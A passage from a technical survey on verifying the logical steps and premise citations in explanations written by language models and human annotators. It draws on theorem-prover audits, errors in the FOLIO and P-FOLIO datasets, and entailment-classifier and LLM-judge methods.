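The distinction between useful and misleading steps works well in PrOntoQA because each question has only one proof. It would be harder to apply to Lan's question. If the dataset stored only the short proof through premise 3, "Lan passes the course" would count as misleading, even though it leads to graduation in one more step.

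Saparov and He found that the language models of 2022 were fairly good at individual inferences but bad at planning. Most of the models' steps were valid, including many in proofs that failed. Proofs usually went wrong when several valid steps were available and the model took one that led away from the goal. It often never got back to the right path.

Newer models can stop reasoning too early, a related weakness that Canoğlu and Qara saw on ProverQA's hard problems. When a model wrongly answered Uncertain, the prover accepted every step in 71% of cases, almost the same share as for correct True and False answers (75%). But these explanations averaged 4.9 steps instead of 8.7. In a ProofWriter example, the question is whether Bob is green. The premises imply that Bob is smart, therefore furry, therefore big, therefore kind, and therefore not green. Grok 4.3 derived that Bob is smart, stopped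 there, and wrote that nothing connects Bob to being green.

Testing the steps can't reveal this mistake, because the one step is valid and an Uncertain answer has no final claim to test. Showing that the answer should have been False requires running a solver on the full list of premises.

### Which steps a prover rejects

Canoğlu and Qara's results are the most useful for checking citations, because their prover tests each claim against exactly the support the model listed. Across FOLIO, ProofWriter and ProverQA, the five models wrote an average of 4.4 steps per problem, and the prover accepted 93% of the steps. It rejected 15.0% on FOLIO, which has the most natural text, compared with 5.0% on ProofWriter and 4.7% on ProverQA.

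The rate varied even more with the type of inference, as named by the model itself:

| Type of step | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Joining two statements with "and" | 1.9% |
| Taking one part of an "and" statement | 2.5% |
| Modus ponens: from "if A then B" and A to B | 2.8% |
| Disjunctive syllogism: from "A or B" and "not A" to B | 4.0% |
| Universal instantiation: applying a general rule to an individual | 11.5% |
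| Compound: several inferences at once | 21.5% |
| Semantic equivalence: saying the same thing in other words | 28.7% |

A compound step is acceptable in itself. Lan's step 1, for example, combines two facts and applies a general rule to them. But a compound step needs more support than a simple one, and it is easier to forget some of it. Canoğlu and Qara measured this by comparing each step's support list with the reasoning the model wrote for that step. The reasoning used a premise or earlier step missing from the list in 25.5% of rejected compound steps, but in only 4.2% of accepted ones. For steps of all types, the figures were 11.6% and 1.7%.

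Some rejected steps, like Lan's faulty step 1, therefore have reasonable logic but an incomplete citation, and adding the missing number may be enough to repair them. Most rejections have other causes, such as reliance on knowledge missing from the premises. In one FOLIO problem, all restaurants rated above 9 are on a list of recommendations, and DeepSeek V4 Flash concluded that Subway is on the list if its rating is above 9. The prover rejected this because no premise establishes that Subway is a restaurant. This kind of gap helps to explain why universal instantiation, which looks trivial, fails four times as often as modus ponens.

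In another problem, a premise places Beijing in northern China, and a model concluded that Beijing is not in southern China. The prover rejected this step too, because the premises don't rule out its being in both. Most readers would accept both steps, but whether a checker should accept them depends on the purpose of the explanation. For university rules, it seems better to make the model state the assumption, because a harmless-looking assumption about who counts as a "student" can decide a case.

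A third group consists of remarks about the reasoning itself, such as "No information about whether the lion likes the dog is present". This may be true, but it is about the premises, not the lion, so it has no sensible translation into the same logic.

The prover may reject a step because it runs out of time or because the translation is unusable or wrong, so the rejection rate isn't an error rate. Canoğlu and Qara leave rejected steps out of the later reasoning but don't treat them as proof of a mistake. It would help to report steps for which the solver finds a countermodel separately from those that are only unconfirmed because it finds neither a proof nor a countermodel. A countermodel gives the reader a definite situation to examine, and anyone can check whether the formulas match the text.

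A prover can also wrongly accept a step, and a consistency test can catch many of these errors. When Canoğlu and Qara's prover took over the questions that a model had left Uncertain, it changed 378 answers, 52 of them to a wrong label. In 41 of those 52, the formulas contradicted each other, mostly because of translation errors. A consistency test would have stopped all 41, along with 28 changes that were correct only by luck.

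Even with these flaws, the step checks give some indication of whether an answer is correct. The models answered correctly more often when the prover accepted every step than when it accepted only some (91.3% against 65.5% on ProofWriter, 87.4% against 78.5% on FOLIO, and 65.3% against 57.1% on ProverQA). Testing the link from the steps to the answer can also expose wrong answers. On these three datasets, the models gave a wrong True or False answer in only 83 of 3,085 cases, and in 58 of those 83 the model had either claimed no link or claimed one that the prover rejected. One of them is the Beijing answer, where the model answered False but FOLIO's label is Uncertain.

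### Explanations that cite nothing

Most text that language models write has no premise numbers. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, describe a method for checking such text, which finds the premises itself. It goes through the reasoning one step at a time and keeps a growing set of formulas that it has already established. For each step, it does the following:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula, using the existing predicates if possible. If they aren't enough, it adds new ones and tries again, up to three times. If this fails, the step is "untranslatable".
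2. Z3 tests whether the established formulas entail the negation of the step. If so, the step is a "contradiction".
3. Z3 tests whether the established formulas entail the step. If so, the step passes and its formula joins the set.
4. If they entail neither, a language model looks for premises in the source text or in common sense that would support the step. The method discards any that contradict the established formulas. If the rest are enough to entail the step, it passes. If not, it is "ungrounded".

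After a failure, the method records the error and continues with the next step. In an optional stage, a language model judges whether each premise comes from the source text or is acceptable as common sense.

In the example from Feng and colleagues, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, and a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies for a benefit. The question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023. One step is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. The text doesn't state this, but it follows once the method adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.

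The example also shows that two of the failure types are easy to confuse. Feng and colleagues write that the method would report a contradiction if the step had been "at most 15", but by their own formulas the step would be ungrounded. A 14-year-old satisfies both "at most 18" and "at most 15", so both claims can be true. A contradiction would need a premise that sets a minimum age, such as that people are at least as old as the difference in years minus one.

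They tested the method on explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that also did the translating. Besides ProofWriter, they used SARA (tax law questions) and BioASQ (biomedical questions).

| Dataset | Explanations that pass | Correct answers among those that pass | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |

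On ProofWriter, passing is a good sign that the answer is correct. Failing is much weaker evidence that it is wrong, because about 61% of the explanations that failed still had a correct answer. On BioASQ, passing makes little difference, because about 80% of the explanations that failed also had correct answers. SARA is the closest of the three to university regulations, and there the method couldn't confirm five out of six explanations. The most common failure was an ungrounded step. The correctness figures concern only the answers, and Feng and colleagues don't report how often a passing explanation contains a step that a careful reader would reject.

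The method depends heavily on finding premises. With that part switched off, only 3.3% of the ProofWriter explanations passed, though all of those had correct answers. But finding premises also makes the method unsuitable for checking citations. In the faulty explanation, "Lan passed the lab exam (4), and so passes the course (1)," the method finds that the established formulas don't entail the claim and searches the text for support. It can then add premise 5, and the step passes. This shows that the text can support the step, but the explanation still doesn't mention the report. To test citations, a checker has to restrict the search to the premises the step cites.

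The premises it finds may also be unnecessary or inappropriate. On ProofWriter, the language model used as a judge approved 96.4% of the premises taken from the text and 90.5% of those from common sense, but rated only 77.4% of the common-sense premises as necessary. ProofWriter's questions are supposed to need no outside knowledge, so it is doubtful whether common-sense premises belong in those explanations.

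Feng and colleagues also showed the errors to the model and asked it to revise its reasoning. The share of ProofWriter explanations that passed rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but the share of correct answers fell slightly, from 75.8% to 74.1%. The accuracy of the explanations that passed also fell, from 94.1% to 90.1%. More explanations can therefore pass without the answers improving, so anyone who uses a step checker to improve a system should measure the answers separately.

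Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, also checked reasoning without citations, on a larger scale. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on generated logic problems in which it chose which of four statements follows from the given facts and rules. The training rewarded only correct final answers, so the model could have learned to answer well despite nonsensical reasoning. They therefore gave the trained model 500 new problems, took four responses to each, and examined the reasoning in the 1,768 responses with a correct answer.

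A simple parser extracted every statement of the form "someone is (or is not) something", except hypothetical ones, which it recognised by words such as "suppose". A theorem prover then tested each statement. The responses contained an average of 50.5 such statements, about 89,000 in all, and 94.6% were entailed by the facts of the problem. In 89.4% of the responses, the earlier statements entailed the final answer. Wang and colleagues regard the other 10.6% as an upper limit on the share of unsupported answers, because their method also counts some valid arguments as failures, such as those that rule out the other three options or skip a step.

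The "proof-faithfulness audit" measures validity, not whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. A model could choose an answer first, then write 50 true statements to support it, and still pass.

The test is also more lenient than a check of step validity, because it compares each statement with the whole problem and not with the reasons given for it. It would accept "Lan passed the lab exam, and so passes the course", since the full list implies that Lan passes the course. At 50.5 statements per response, a rate of 94.6% still leaves an average of nearly three that don't follow, all in responses with correct answers. A comparison model trained on complete proofs did better, with 98.2% of statements entailed, but it wrote only 6.6 statements per response.

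### Proofs that need no translation

Every result so far depends on turning English into formulas. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, avoid this by giving models problems in symbols and asking for proofs in the same form. The logic is propositional, so it has "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" but no individuals or "for all". The proof language is small enough to describe in a few pages of the prompt. A program checks every line, so any error is in the proof and not in a translation.

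They tested 24 models released between late 2024 and early 2026 on 400 fairly easy problems, and sorted the failed proofs by their first error. The six classes have close counterparts in explanations written in English:

| First error | What goes wrong | A counterpart in Lan's case |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The program can't read the proof, for example because a part of it contains only comments | A passage with no recognisable claim or support |
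| Formula not established | A rule uses something that is not a premise, a current assumption or an earlier result | "Lan passes the course, so Lan may graduate (2)", with nothing to show that Lan passes |
| Malformed rule application | A rule is applied to formulas of the wrong shape | "Lan doesn't pass the course, so Lan may not graduate (2)" |
| Malformed assumption | An argument starts from an assumption that isn't a formula | "Assume the second case", when nobody has said what that case is |
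| Wrong conclusion | A rule gives a different result from the one stated, or the whole proof proves something else | An explanation that stops at "Lan passes the course" |
| Unbound identifier | The proof uses a name that it never defined | A citation of premise 9 |

Syntax errors are a minority for most models, and the first errors of stronger models tend to be logical. The classification covers only the first error in each proof, so a proof with a bad reference at the start may contain worse mistakes later. Testing each step separately avoids this problem, because the checker can still test later steps after an early failure.

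Arkoudas and Batzoglou scored the proofs twice, once with a strict checker and once with a tolerant one. The tolerant checker repairs small slips in notation. It also accepts "B and A" in place of "A and B", ignores double negations, and overlooks it when a model names the rule for the left part of an "and" statement but takes the right part. It still rejects a conclusion that doesn't follow. The difference was large, with an average gain of 19 percentage points:

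| Model | Strict checker | Tolerant checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% |

Although Gemini 2.5 Pro described a correct strategy in English for one proof, the strict checker rejected the proof because it grouped three statements joined by "and" from the left, and the proof language groups them from the right. GPT-4o gained little because its proofs usually had more serious faults.

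The tolerant result is the relevant one for explanations addressed to students, who generally don't care whether an explanation names the right rule for splitting an "and" statement. A solver that tests entailment is automatically tolerant, since it checks only whether the claim follows, not which rule is named.

The same models also had to check 300 proofs that others had written. Half were wrong, and for those the model had to identify the first error. Gemini 3.1 Pro told correct proofs from incorrect ones 97% of the time, and scored 94% when it also had to identify the error. GPT-4o scored 51% on the first measure, no better than guessing, and 23% on the second. OpenAI's o3 scored 92% and 82%, so even a fairly strong model sometimes recognized that a proof was wrong but couldn't identify the first error.

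## When the reference explanation or its formal translation is wrong

A solver may reject a correct step, or a system's correct citations may differ from the stored ones, because the dataset's formula for a premise is wrong, a program mistranslated the step, or the person who wrote the reference explanation made a mistake. These errors are common enough that a failed check is weak evidence against a system until someone has ruled them out.

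The most detailed evidence comes from Ansari and Liza, who tested P-FOLIO's human-written, step-by-step proofs for FOLIO's conclusions. They did not test any AI system's reasoning, so every fault they found was either in material that researchers use to grade such systems or in Ansari and Liza's own translation of that material.

### Formulas that don't support their labels

Before testing any steps, Ansari and Liza looked for problems with usable formulas:

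| Requirement | Problems left |
|---|---|
| None | 1,434 |
| The problem has a human-written proof | 871 |
| The label is True or False | 868 |
| A program can read the formulas | 763 |
| The premises entail what the label requires | 409 |
| The entailment doesn't depend on adding or removing a bracket | 386 |

The largest loss after the first step is the 354 problems (46% of the 763) whose formulas are readable but don't support their own label. In Lan's case, this would mean that the dataset's answer is True, but a solver given all the premises finds a situation in which Lan may not graduate.

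Simple rules explain 208 of the 354:

- In 75, the conclusion uses a predicate that appears in no premise.
- In 45, the same thing has different names in different formulas.
- In 37, the conclusion names an individual that appears in no premise.
- In 28, a variable has no "for all" or "there exists".
- In 23, replacing one symbol in the conclusion restores the entailment.

Most of these look like clerical errors, such as writing CanGraduate in the conclusion but MayGraduate in the premises. Ansari and Liza leave the cause of the other 146 mismatches open.

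The figure is surprisingly high, because Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues had used an inference engine to check FOLIO's syntax and labels. *LINC* (2023), which combines language models with a theorem prover, reports fewer mismatches in FOLIO's validation set, the part reserved for testing during development. It found that 8 of 204 labels disagree with their formulas, and that another 14 examples have unbalanced brackets or the wrong number of formulas. In *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents*, Ni, Xiao and Liang (2026) confirmed 154 of 203 validation labels directly with the prover Vampire, leaving 24% unconfirmed.

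Ansari and Liza's rate is higher partly because they left out problems labelled Uncertain. A typo usually breaks a proof, and a solver that finds no proof either way returns Uncertain, so problems with that label tend to pass even if their formulas are faulty. In the validation set used by Ni, Xiao and Liang, 134 examples are labelled True or False. Even if all 49 unconfirmed labels were among them, the rate would be 37%. Ansari and Liza's comparable rate, which includes unreadable formulas, is 53%. Different releases of FOLIO and different rules for reading sloppy formulas may explain the rest of the gap.

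### What happened when people corrected the formulas

A solver can find formulas that don't fit their label, but someone has to read the sentences to find out why. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers with training in logic did this for FOLIO's validation set and also reviewed 100 examples from MALLS, a collection of sentences and formulas generated by GPT-4.

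The reviewers judged the formula wrong in 42.5% of the FOLIO records and 42% of the MALLS records. According to one MALLS sentence, a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities. Its formula reverses the implication, so it means that every relaxing vacation includes both.

The FOLIO figure is a rate per record, not per sentence. The 275 records consist of 73 whole stories, with about six sentences each, and 202 single conclusions. A story counts as wrong if even one of its sentences is wrong, so the 117 faulty records mean that at least 18% of the roughly 640 sentences have a wrong formula. Of the faulty records, 29 had a syntax error, such as a missing bracket, and the other 88 had a formula that was readable but had the wrong meaning.

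The reviewers also marked 17.8% of the FOLIO records as ambiguous, meaning that more than one formula is defensible. The ambiguity often comes from the word "if", which sometimes means "if and only if". A regulation such as "A student may graduate if the student passes the course" could be read either way, and the reading determines whether "Lan may graduate" implies that Lan passed the course. These judgements are partly subjective. Before discussing their differences, the two reviewers disagreed about whether a formula was correct in 9.1% of the FOLIO records, and about ambiguity in 10.2%.

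With the original formulas, Z3's result differed from the stored label 18% of the time. Brunello and colleagues changed 17 of the 202 labels (8.4%). Ni, Xiao and Liang reported possible label errors in only about three (1.5%) of almost the same examples, but their method may have hidden others. When the prover's result contradicted a label, one language model diagnosed the formulas and another edited them until they produced the expected label. If the label is wrong, this process can end only in a wrong formula or a request for manual review. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) take a similar risk when they check LLM reasoning in *Beyond Correctness*, because they retry a translation if its result contradicts the stored label.

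The corrections had a large effect on model scores. Brunello and colleagues gave three models a sentence and a list of predicates, and counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula:

| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |
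| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |

Errors in FOLIO had hidden most of the difference between the models. With the errors corrected, Gemma's lead over GPT-4o-mini grew from 2.5 points to 12.7. But the corrected test also gave the models a corrected list of predicates, so some of that increase may come from clearer instructions rather than better references.

### Translating the human-written steps

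P-FOLIO's intermediate steps have no formulas, so Ansari and Liza used OpenAI's o3-mini to translate the steps into logic. They told the model to transcribe each step exactly, even if it looked wrong, because correcting a mistake would hide it. The model could use only predicates and names already in the problem's formulas, and had to leave a step blank if these weren't enough. It produced usable formulas for 1,371 of 1,514 steps (90.6%).

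They chose o3-mini because of its results in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025). Given the right predicates, o3-mini matched the reference formula for 80% of FOLIO's premises, and for 94% of a set of logic exercises with carefully checked formulas. Part of the difference comes from errors in FOLIO. The researchers examined 302 sentences for which both o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini had been marked wrong in every run, and found that the reference formula was at fault in 93 of them. For "Some musicians love music", FOLIO had ∃x (Musician(x) → Love(x, music)), which is true if anything exists that is not a musician. The model had correctly used "and" instead of "if … then".

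Ansari and Liza manually compared 50 randomly chosen steps that passed the solver test with their formulas, to see whether bad translations were causing steps to pass. They judged 46 translations faithful (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 97%). Three were stronger than the original sentence, for example because "or" had become "one or the other but not both". The remaining one changed the meaning by treating a predicate as the name of an individual.

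A translation that changes a claim's meaning is worse than one that only makes it too strong, because it can make an invalid step pass. If the cited premises entail the stronger claim, they also entail the weaker one that the person wrote. However, a later step may rely on the extra content.

The audit covered only steps that had passed. Mistranslations probably fail more often than faithful translations do, so the 92% figure may be too high for all translated steps.

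### How the human proofs did

Ansari and Liza could not test 66 of the translated steps. Of these, 48 cite an earlier step that the released proof doesn't contain, such as D10 in the haunted-house proof. They used Z3 to test each of the other 1,305 against the premises and earlier steps the annotator cited. If a step failed, they tested it again against the full list of original premises.

| Result | Steps |
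|---|---|
| The cited support entails the claim | 1,075 |
| Only the full list of premises entails the claim | 191 |
| Even the full list doesn't entail the claim | 39 |

So 230 steps (17.6%) did not follow from their citations, but in 191 of these the claim itself was a consequence of the premises.

The clearest example of an incomplete citation comes from a problem with two premises. Premise 1 is that Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician, and premise 2 is that Schmidt was a member of the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The conclusion is that some German politician belonged to both. The annotator's proof has one step, which cites only premise 2. That premise doesn't establish that Schmidt was German or a politician, so the step also needs premise 1.

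If the annotator leaves one of two required premises out of the reference, a system that correctly cites both gets an F1 of 0.67 and an exact-match score of zero. A system that makes the same omission as the annotator gets full marks on both measures.

Of the 386 proofs, 202 (52.3%) passed, meaning that every translated step followed from its cited support and the proof established the answer. Another 173 had at least one failed step, and 11 had no failed step but did not establish the answer. A proof can fail because of a missing reference or a bad translation as well as faulty reasoning, so the pass rate does not measure how well people reason.

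### The 39 claims that don't follow

Ansari and Liza examined the remaining 39 steps by hand and traced each to one of three sources:

| Source of the error | Steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human reasoning | 21 | The annotator turns "not both" into "neither". |
| Translation of the step | 11 | The premise's formula treats "Wildfeed" as a kind of thing, but the step's formula treats it as an individual. |
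| Dataset's formula | 7 | A premise describes Bob as a businessman, but its formula includes only that Bob is a business person. |

The "neither" example comes from a story about music. Its sixth premise is that "As It Was" by Harry Styles is not both a 12th-century work and classical music that Max listens to. The annotator concluded from this that the song is neither, citing De Morgan's law. But the law only implies that at least one of the two descriptions is false, and the premise leaves open which. The mistake is easy to miss because the song obviously isn't from the 12th century, even though the premises don't establish this.

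In the Bob example, the annotator correctly wrote "Bob is a businessman", and the translation preserved this. The step failed only because the dataset's formula had lost that information. For the 11 translation errors, correcting the step's formula by hand made the claim pass.

### Incomplete citations or bad inferences?

Ansari and Liza conclude that most failed steps reflect incomplete or mismatched citations rather than unsupported claims. The 191 claims do have support somewhere on the list, but this doesn't show that the annotator reasoned correctly and merely left a number out of the citation.

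Suppose an explanation has already used premises 3, 4 and 5 to show that Lan may graduate. It continues: "Whoever passes the course may graduate (2), so Lan passed the course." This fallacy is called affirming the consequent. Premise 2 doesn't imply that everyone who may graduate passed the course, and premise 3 gives Lan another way to graduate. The solver rightly rejects the step. But premises 1, 4 and 5 entail that Lan did pass the course, so the claim passes the recheck, and the fallacy is grouped with the missing citation about Schmidt.

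The recheck can't distinguish the two because adding premises never removes a consequence. Adding citations can therefore "repair" any of the 191 steps, however bad the original inference was.

The story about music shows that this can happen with real annotations. The full list of premises entails the first half of the annotator's claim, that the song is not classical music that Max listens to, but premise 6 alone does not. If the annotator had claimed only that half, the same misuse of De Morgan's law would have passed the recheck.

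A citation can also be wrong rather than incomplete. In the haunted-house proof given as a sample in the P-FOLIO paper, premise 5 is that the LaLaurie House is either a creepy haunted house or a terrifying Halloween building. Step D4 is that creepy haunted houses are not skyscrapers, and D5 is that terrifying Halloween buildings are not either. Step D6 is that the house is not a skyscraper or is a terrifying Halloween building. This follows from premise 5 and D4, but the annotator cited premise 5 and D5. The next step needs D5 but cites D4, so the two numbers have probably been swapped.

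Minimal sufficient sets can help to sort these cases. For each claim that passes the recheck, a checker can list the minimal sets of premises and earlier steps that entail it, and compare them with what the annotator cited:

| Claim | Cited | A minimal sufficient set | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A German politician belonged to both bodies | 2 | 1, 2 | Missing citation |
| The LaLaurie House is not a skyscraper or is a terrifying Halloween building | 5, D5 | 5, D4 | Wrong number |
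| Lan passed the course | 2, "Lan may graduate" | 1, 4, 5 | Invalid inference |

If some minimal set contains everything the annotator cited, the citation may just be incomplete. In Lan's case, the only minimal set contains none of the premises the explanation cites, which suggests that the claim is true for reasons unrelated to the argument.

Even this comparison doesn't always separate an omitted citation from a reasoning error. The writer of the earlier faulty step, "Lan passed the lab exam (4), and so passes the course (1)," may have believed that the exam alone was enough. The step still looks like a simple omission because the minimal set {1, 4, 5} contains both cited premises. If premise 5, that Lan submitted the report, were not on the list, the same sentence would fail the recheck, and Ansari and Liza would count it as a human reasoning error, even if the writer had reasoned in the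 same way.

They don't report how many of the 191 are omissions, wrong numbers or fallacies, so the number of human reasoning errors among the 230 failed steps could be anywhere from 21 to 212. Most of the 191 are probably citation mistakes, because P-FOLIO's rules allowed at most two citations per step, which encourages omissions, and a second annotator checked each proof. But nobody seems to have tested this.

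The same goes for Zheng and colleagues, who test each step of an LLM's reasoning against all the premises and would mark the fallacious step about Lan as correct.

### Gaps and fallacies in everyday explanations

People can tell a gap in an explanation from a fallacy, at least roughly. In *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021) translated human-written explanations into logic by hand and sorted them into five classes. The explanations came from three datasets. Those in WorldTree and QASC explain answers to science questions, and those in e-SNLI explain why one everyday sentence follows from another.

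| Class | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, all premises needed | 12.2% | 17.6% | 31.4% | 20.4% |
| Valid, some premises unnecessary | 26.5% | 7.8% | 31.4% | 21.9% |
| Missing a plausible premise | 38.8% | 21.6% | 17.6% | 26.0% |
| Logical error | 6.1% | 17.6% | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| No discernible argument | 16.3% | 35.3% | 9.8% | 20.5% |

On average, 57.7% of the explanations were invalid, although many looked coherent. In one WorldTree example, the question is which trait of bean plants is not affected by changes in the environment, and the answer is seed type. The explanation includes the facts that seed type is inherited and that the environment affects acquired characteristics. For the answer to follow, it also needs two premises that most readers would supply without noticing: that the environment affects only acquired characteristics, and that anything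 affected by a change in the environment counts as affected by the environment.

In one QASC example, the explanation for why chordates are vertebrates is that both have a closed circulatory system. This is a fallacy because sharing a property doesn't make one group part of the other, and no harmless extra premise would repair the argument.

The percentages are rough. Valentino and colleagues describe samples of 100 explanations per dataset, but their percentages fit 49 explanations from WorldTree and 51 from each of the other datasets, so the samples were probably about half that size. Two annotators chose the same class for about 72% of the examples they both classified.

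These rates aren't comparable with P-FOLIO's 17.6% rate of failed steps, because P-FOLIO's annotators had a list of premises that was meant to be complete. Still, missing premises were more than twice as common as identifiable logical errors. This weakly supports the view that most of P-FOLIO's 191 failed steps omit premises, but it also suggests that some contain fallacies.

### The order of checks

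In the example about Bob, someone who began with the human proof would have blamed the annotator for a fault in the dataset's formula. Each check relies on the ones before it, so it makes sense to check the annotation first and the system last.

1. **Annotation.** Run the solver on the dataset's formulas before looking at any explanation. The premises should be consistent and should give the stored label. If they don't, compare the formulas with the sentences, and consider that the label may be wrong. Editing the formulas until they give the expected label can hide the error.
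2. **Translation.** Compare the formula of each failed step with its sentence, and also audit a sample of the steps that passed. A formula that a program can't read is easy to notice, but one that runs and has the wrong meaning is not. Ni and colleagues, in *Draft-and-Prune*, generate several translations of each problem and discard those that lead to no answer or to more than one. This catches some errors of meaning, but a wrong translation can still give exactly one answer.
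3. **Reference.** Test the human-written explanation in the same way as the system's. If a step fails, run the recheck, and then compare its citations with the minimal sufficient sets.
4. **System.** Count a disagreement against the system only if the formulas, translations and reference have all passed, and the system's own citation or step still fails. A different but valid proof is not an error.

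Suppose the stored citation for Lan's graduation is {1, 2, 4}, and a system cites {1, 2, 4, 5}. The six formulas match their sentences and support the answer, and the conclusion's formula is also right. But premises 1, 2 and 4 don't entail that Lan may graduate, because Lan might not have submitted the report. The stored citation is therefore wrong, and the system should get full marks.

Reading every formula by hand is slow, but a language model can help reviewers decide where to start. Brunello and colleagues had Gemma 4 judge each formula as right, wrong or unclear, and propose a correction where needed. They then simulated a perfect reviewer who checked the unclear formulas first, then those judged wrong. FOLIO's validation set reached 90% accuracy after the reviewer had seen about 20% of the records, compared with 76% when reviewing the original records in random order. The 20% figure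 assumes that the model's corrections replace the original formulas in records nobody has reviewed.

Another option is to discard doubtful problems, as Ansari and Liza did, but this removes most of the data. Of the 871 problems with a human-written proof, only 202 (23%) passed every check. For scoring citations, a small set of sound references is still more useful than a large one in which a correct citation can lose points.

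## Judging steps without translating them into logic

Some steps, including about one in ten of P-FOLIO's, never get a usable formula, and translating thousands of explanations by hand takes too long. A trained classifier, a language model or a person can instead judge each step in ordinary language. Such judges can handle any sentence, including one that relies on common sense, but their verdicts are not proofs, so users need to know how often they are wrong.

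### Scores from entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier is a program trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Given a new pair, it returns a probability for each label.

Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, defined 18 scores for step-by-step reasoning, each between 0 and 1. Many of them compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that come out similar for texts with similar meanings. The score called Faithfulness-Step, for example, finds the sentence in the given text that most resembles each step, and averages the results:

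(1/N) Σᵢ [1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, sⱼ)] / 2

Here hᵢ is step i of N, sⱼ is a sentence of the given text, and cos is the similarity of their embeddings. The score measures whether the steps are about the same things as the given text. Despite its name, it does not measure anything about how the model reached its answer.

Two other scores use only a classifier's probability of contradiction. The first subtracts from 1 the highest probability that any step contradicts any sentence of the given text, and the second does the same for pairs of steps. Lan's faulty step, "Lan passed the lab exam (4), and so passes the course (1)", should do well on all of these scores, because it resembles the premises and contradicts none of them. The classifier compares only two sentences at a time. "Lan may not graduate" is incompatible with premises 3, 4 and 5 together but not with any one of them, so even a perfect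 classifier would find no contradiction.

Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, added a test of entailment. Their program splits each step into claims, treats one as the conclusion, and computes the probability that the others entail it. A second score checks the conclusion for contradictions with the given text and earlier conclusions. A third measures how much a step helps to predict the answer:

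gain = log P(answer | earlier steps and this step) − log P(answer | earlier steps)

The probabilities come from trained language models. A step that repeats an earlier one should have a gain near zero. Each score for the whole explanation is the score of its worst step.

The entailment score is the closest of these to the solver's test, if the checker first replaces premise numbers with the premises themselves. It worked well on planted errors. In EntailmentBank proofs, its correlation with the presence of invented information was 0.89, compared with 0.62 for the best ROSCOE score. On real model output, its correlation with people's ratings of overall quality was much lower, at 0.36 for school mathematics and 0.22 for questions about a paragraph. Even these figures are inflated, because Prasad and colleagues report the best of several variants each time.

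### Showing a judge only the cited text

A language model can judge a step directly and give a reason. Early attempts did poorly when the model had to judge a whole solution at once. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo equal numbers of correct and faulty solutions. It accepted 97% of the correct ones but caught only 7% of the faulty ones.

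Their remedy was a format called Natural Program. The model first numbers the statements in the question, then starts each step with a label such as "#4 (by #2)", which means that statement 4 rests on statement 2. For each step, a program writes a new prompt containing only the cited statements, the step and a request to check it. These are the averages over six sets of problems:

| What the judge saw | Worked examples in the prompt | Correct solutions accepted | Faulty solutions caught | Average |
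|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole solution | 2 | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step and all the text before it | 1 | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step and the text it cites | 0 | 75% | 31% | 53% |
| One step and the text it cites | 1 | 85% | 54% | 69% |

Hiding the uncited text raised the average from 57% to 69%, but only when the prompt included a worked example. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, and more than half of that improvement came from one set of questions about dates, where the share of correct solutions accepted rose from 26% to 90%.

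The method can also catch steps that cite too few premises. In one problem, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March (statement 1) and 0.35 inches less fell in April (statement 2). GPT-3.5-turbo correctly calculated 0.46 inches for April but cited only statement 2, which isn't enough to derive that number, and the judge rejected the step.

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to solutions whose steps don't cite their premises. A language model first identifies which earlier steps each step relies on. A judge then checks each step's arithmetic on its own and its logic against those earlier steps. A program follows the links and marks every sound step that depends on a faulty one. The method raised GPT-4o's accuracy in labelling steps by 4 to 11 percentage points on four sets of mathematics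 problems.

Some of that gain comes from the program following the links, rather than from hiding text. When GPT-4o saw everything, it had to notice inherited errors by itself, and it found only 13% of them in wrong solutions to school-level problems. When the program followed the links instead, the figure rose to 45%. For steps that were wrong in themselves, the improvement was smaller, from 48% to 55%.

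The judge also became stricter with good steps. In solutions with correct answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell on three of the four sets, for example from 98.6% to 91.8% on competition problems. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 91.9% to 65.4% on school-level problems. Ling and colleagues found the opposite, that hiding text mainly reduced false alarms, so it is hard to predict which way a new judge will err. Small differences in accuracy also mean little, because the reference labels came from another model, o1-preview. When two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand, they disagreed with five of its error labels.

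This method needs two changes before it can check premise citations. First, the prompt must leave out the premises that a step doesn't cite. The prompt of Mukherjee and colleagues contains the whole question, which in Lan's case includes all six premises, so none of them would be hidden. Second, as with VERICOT, the checker must use the citations in the explanation, not ones that a model finds afterwards.

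### A prompt for Lan's faulty step

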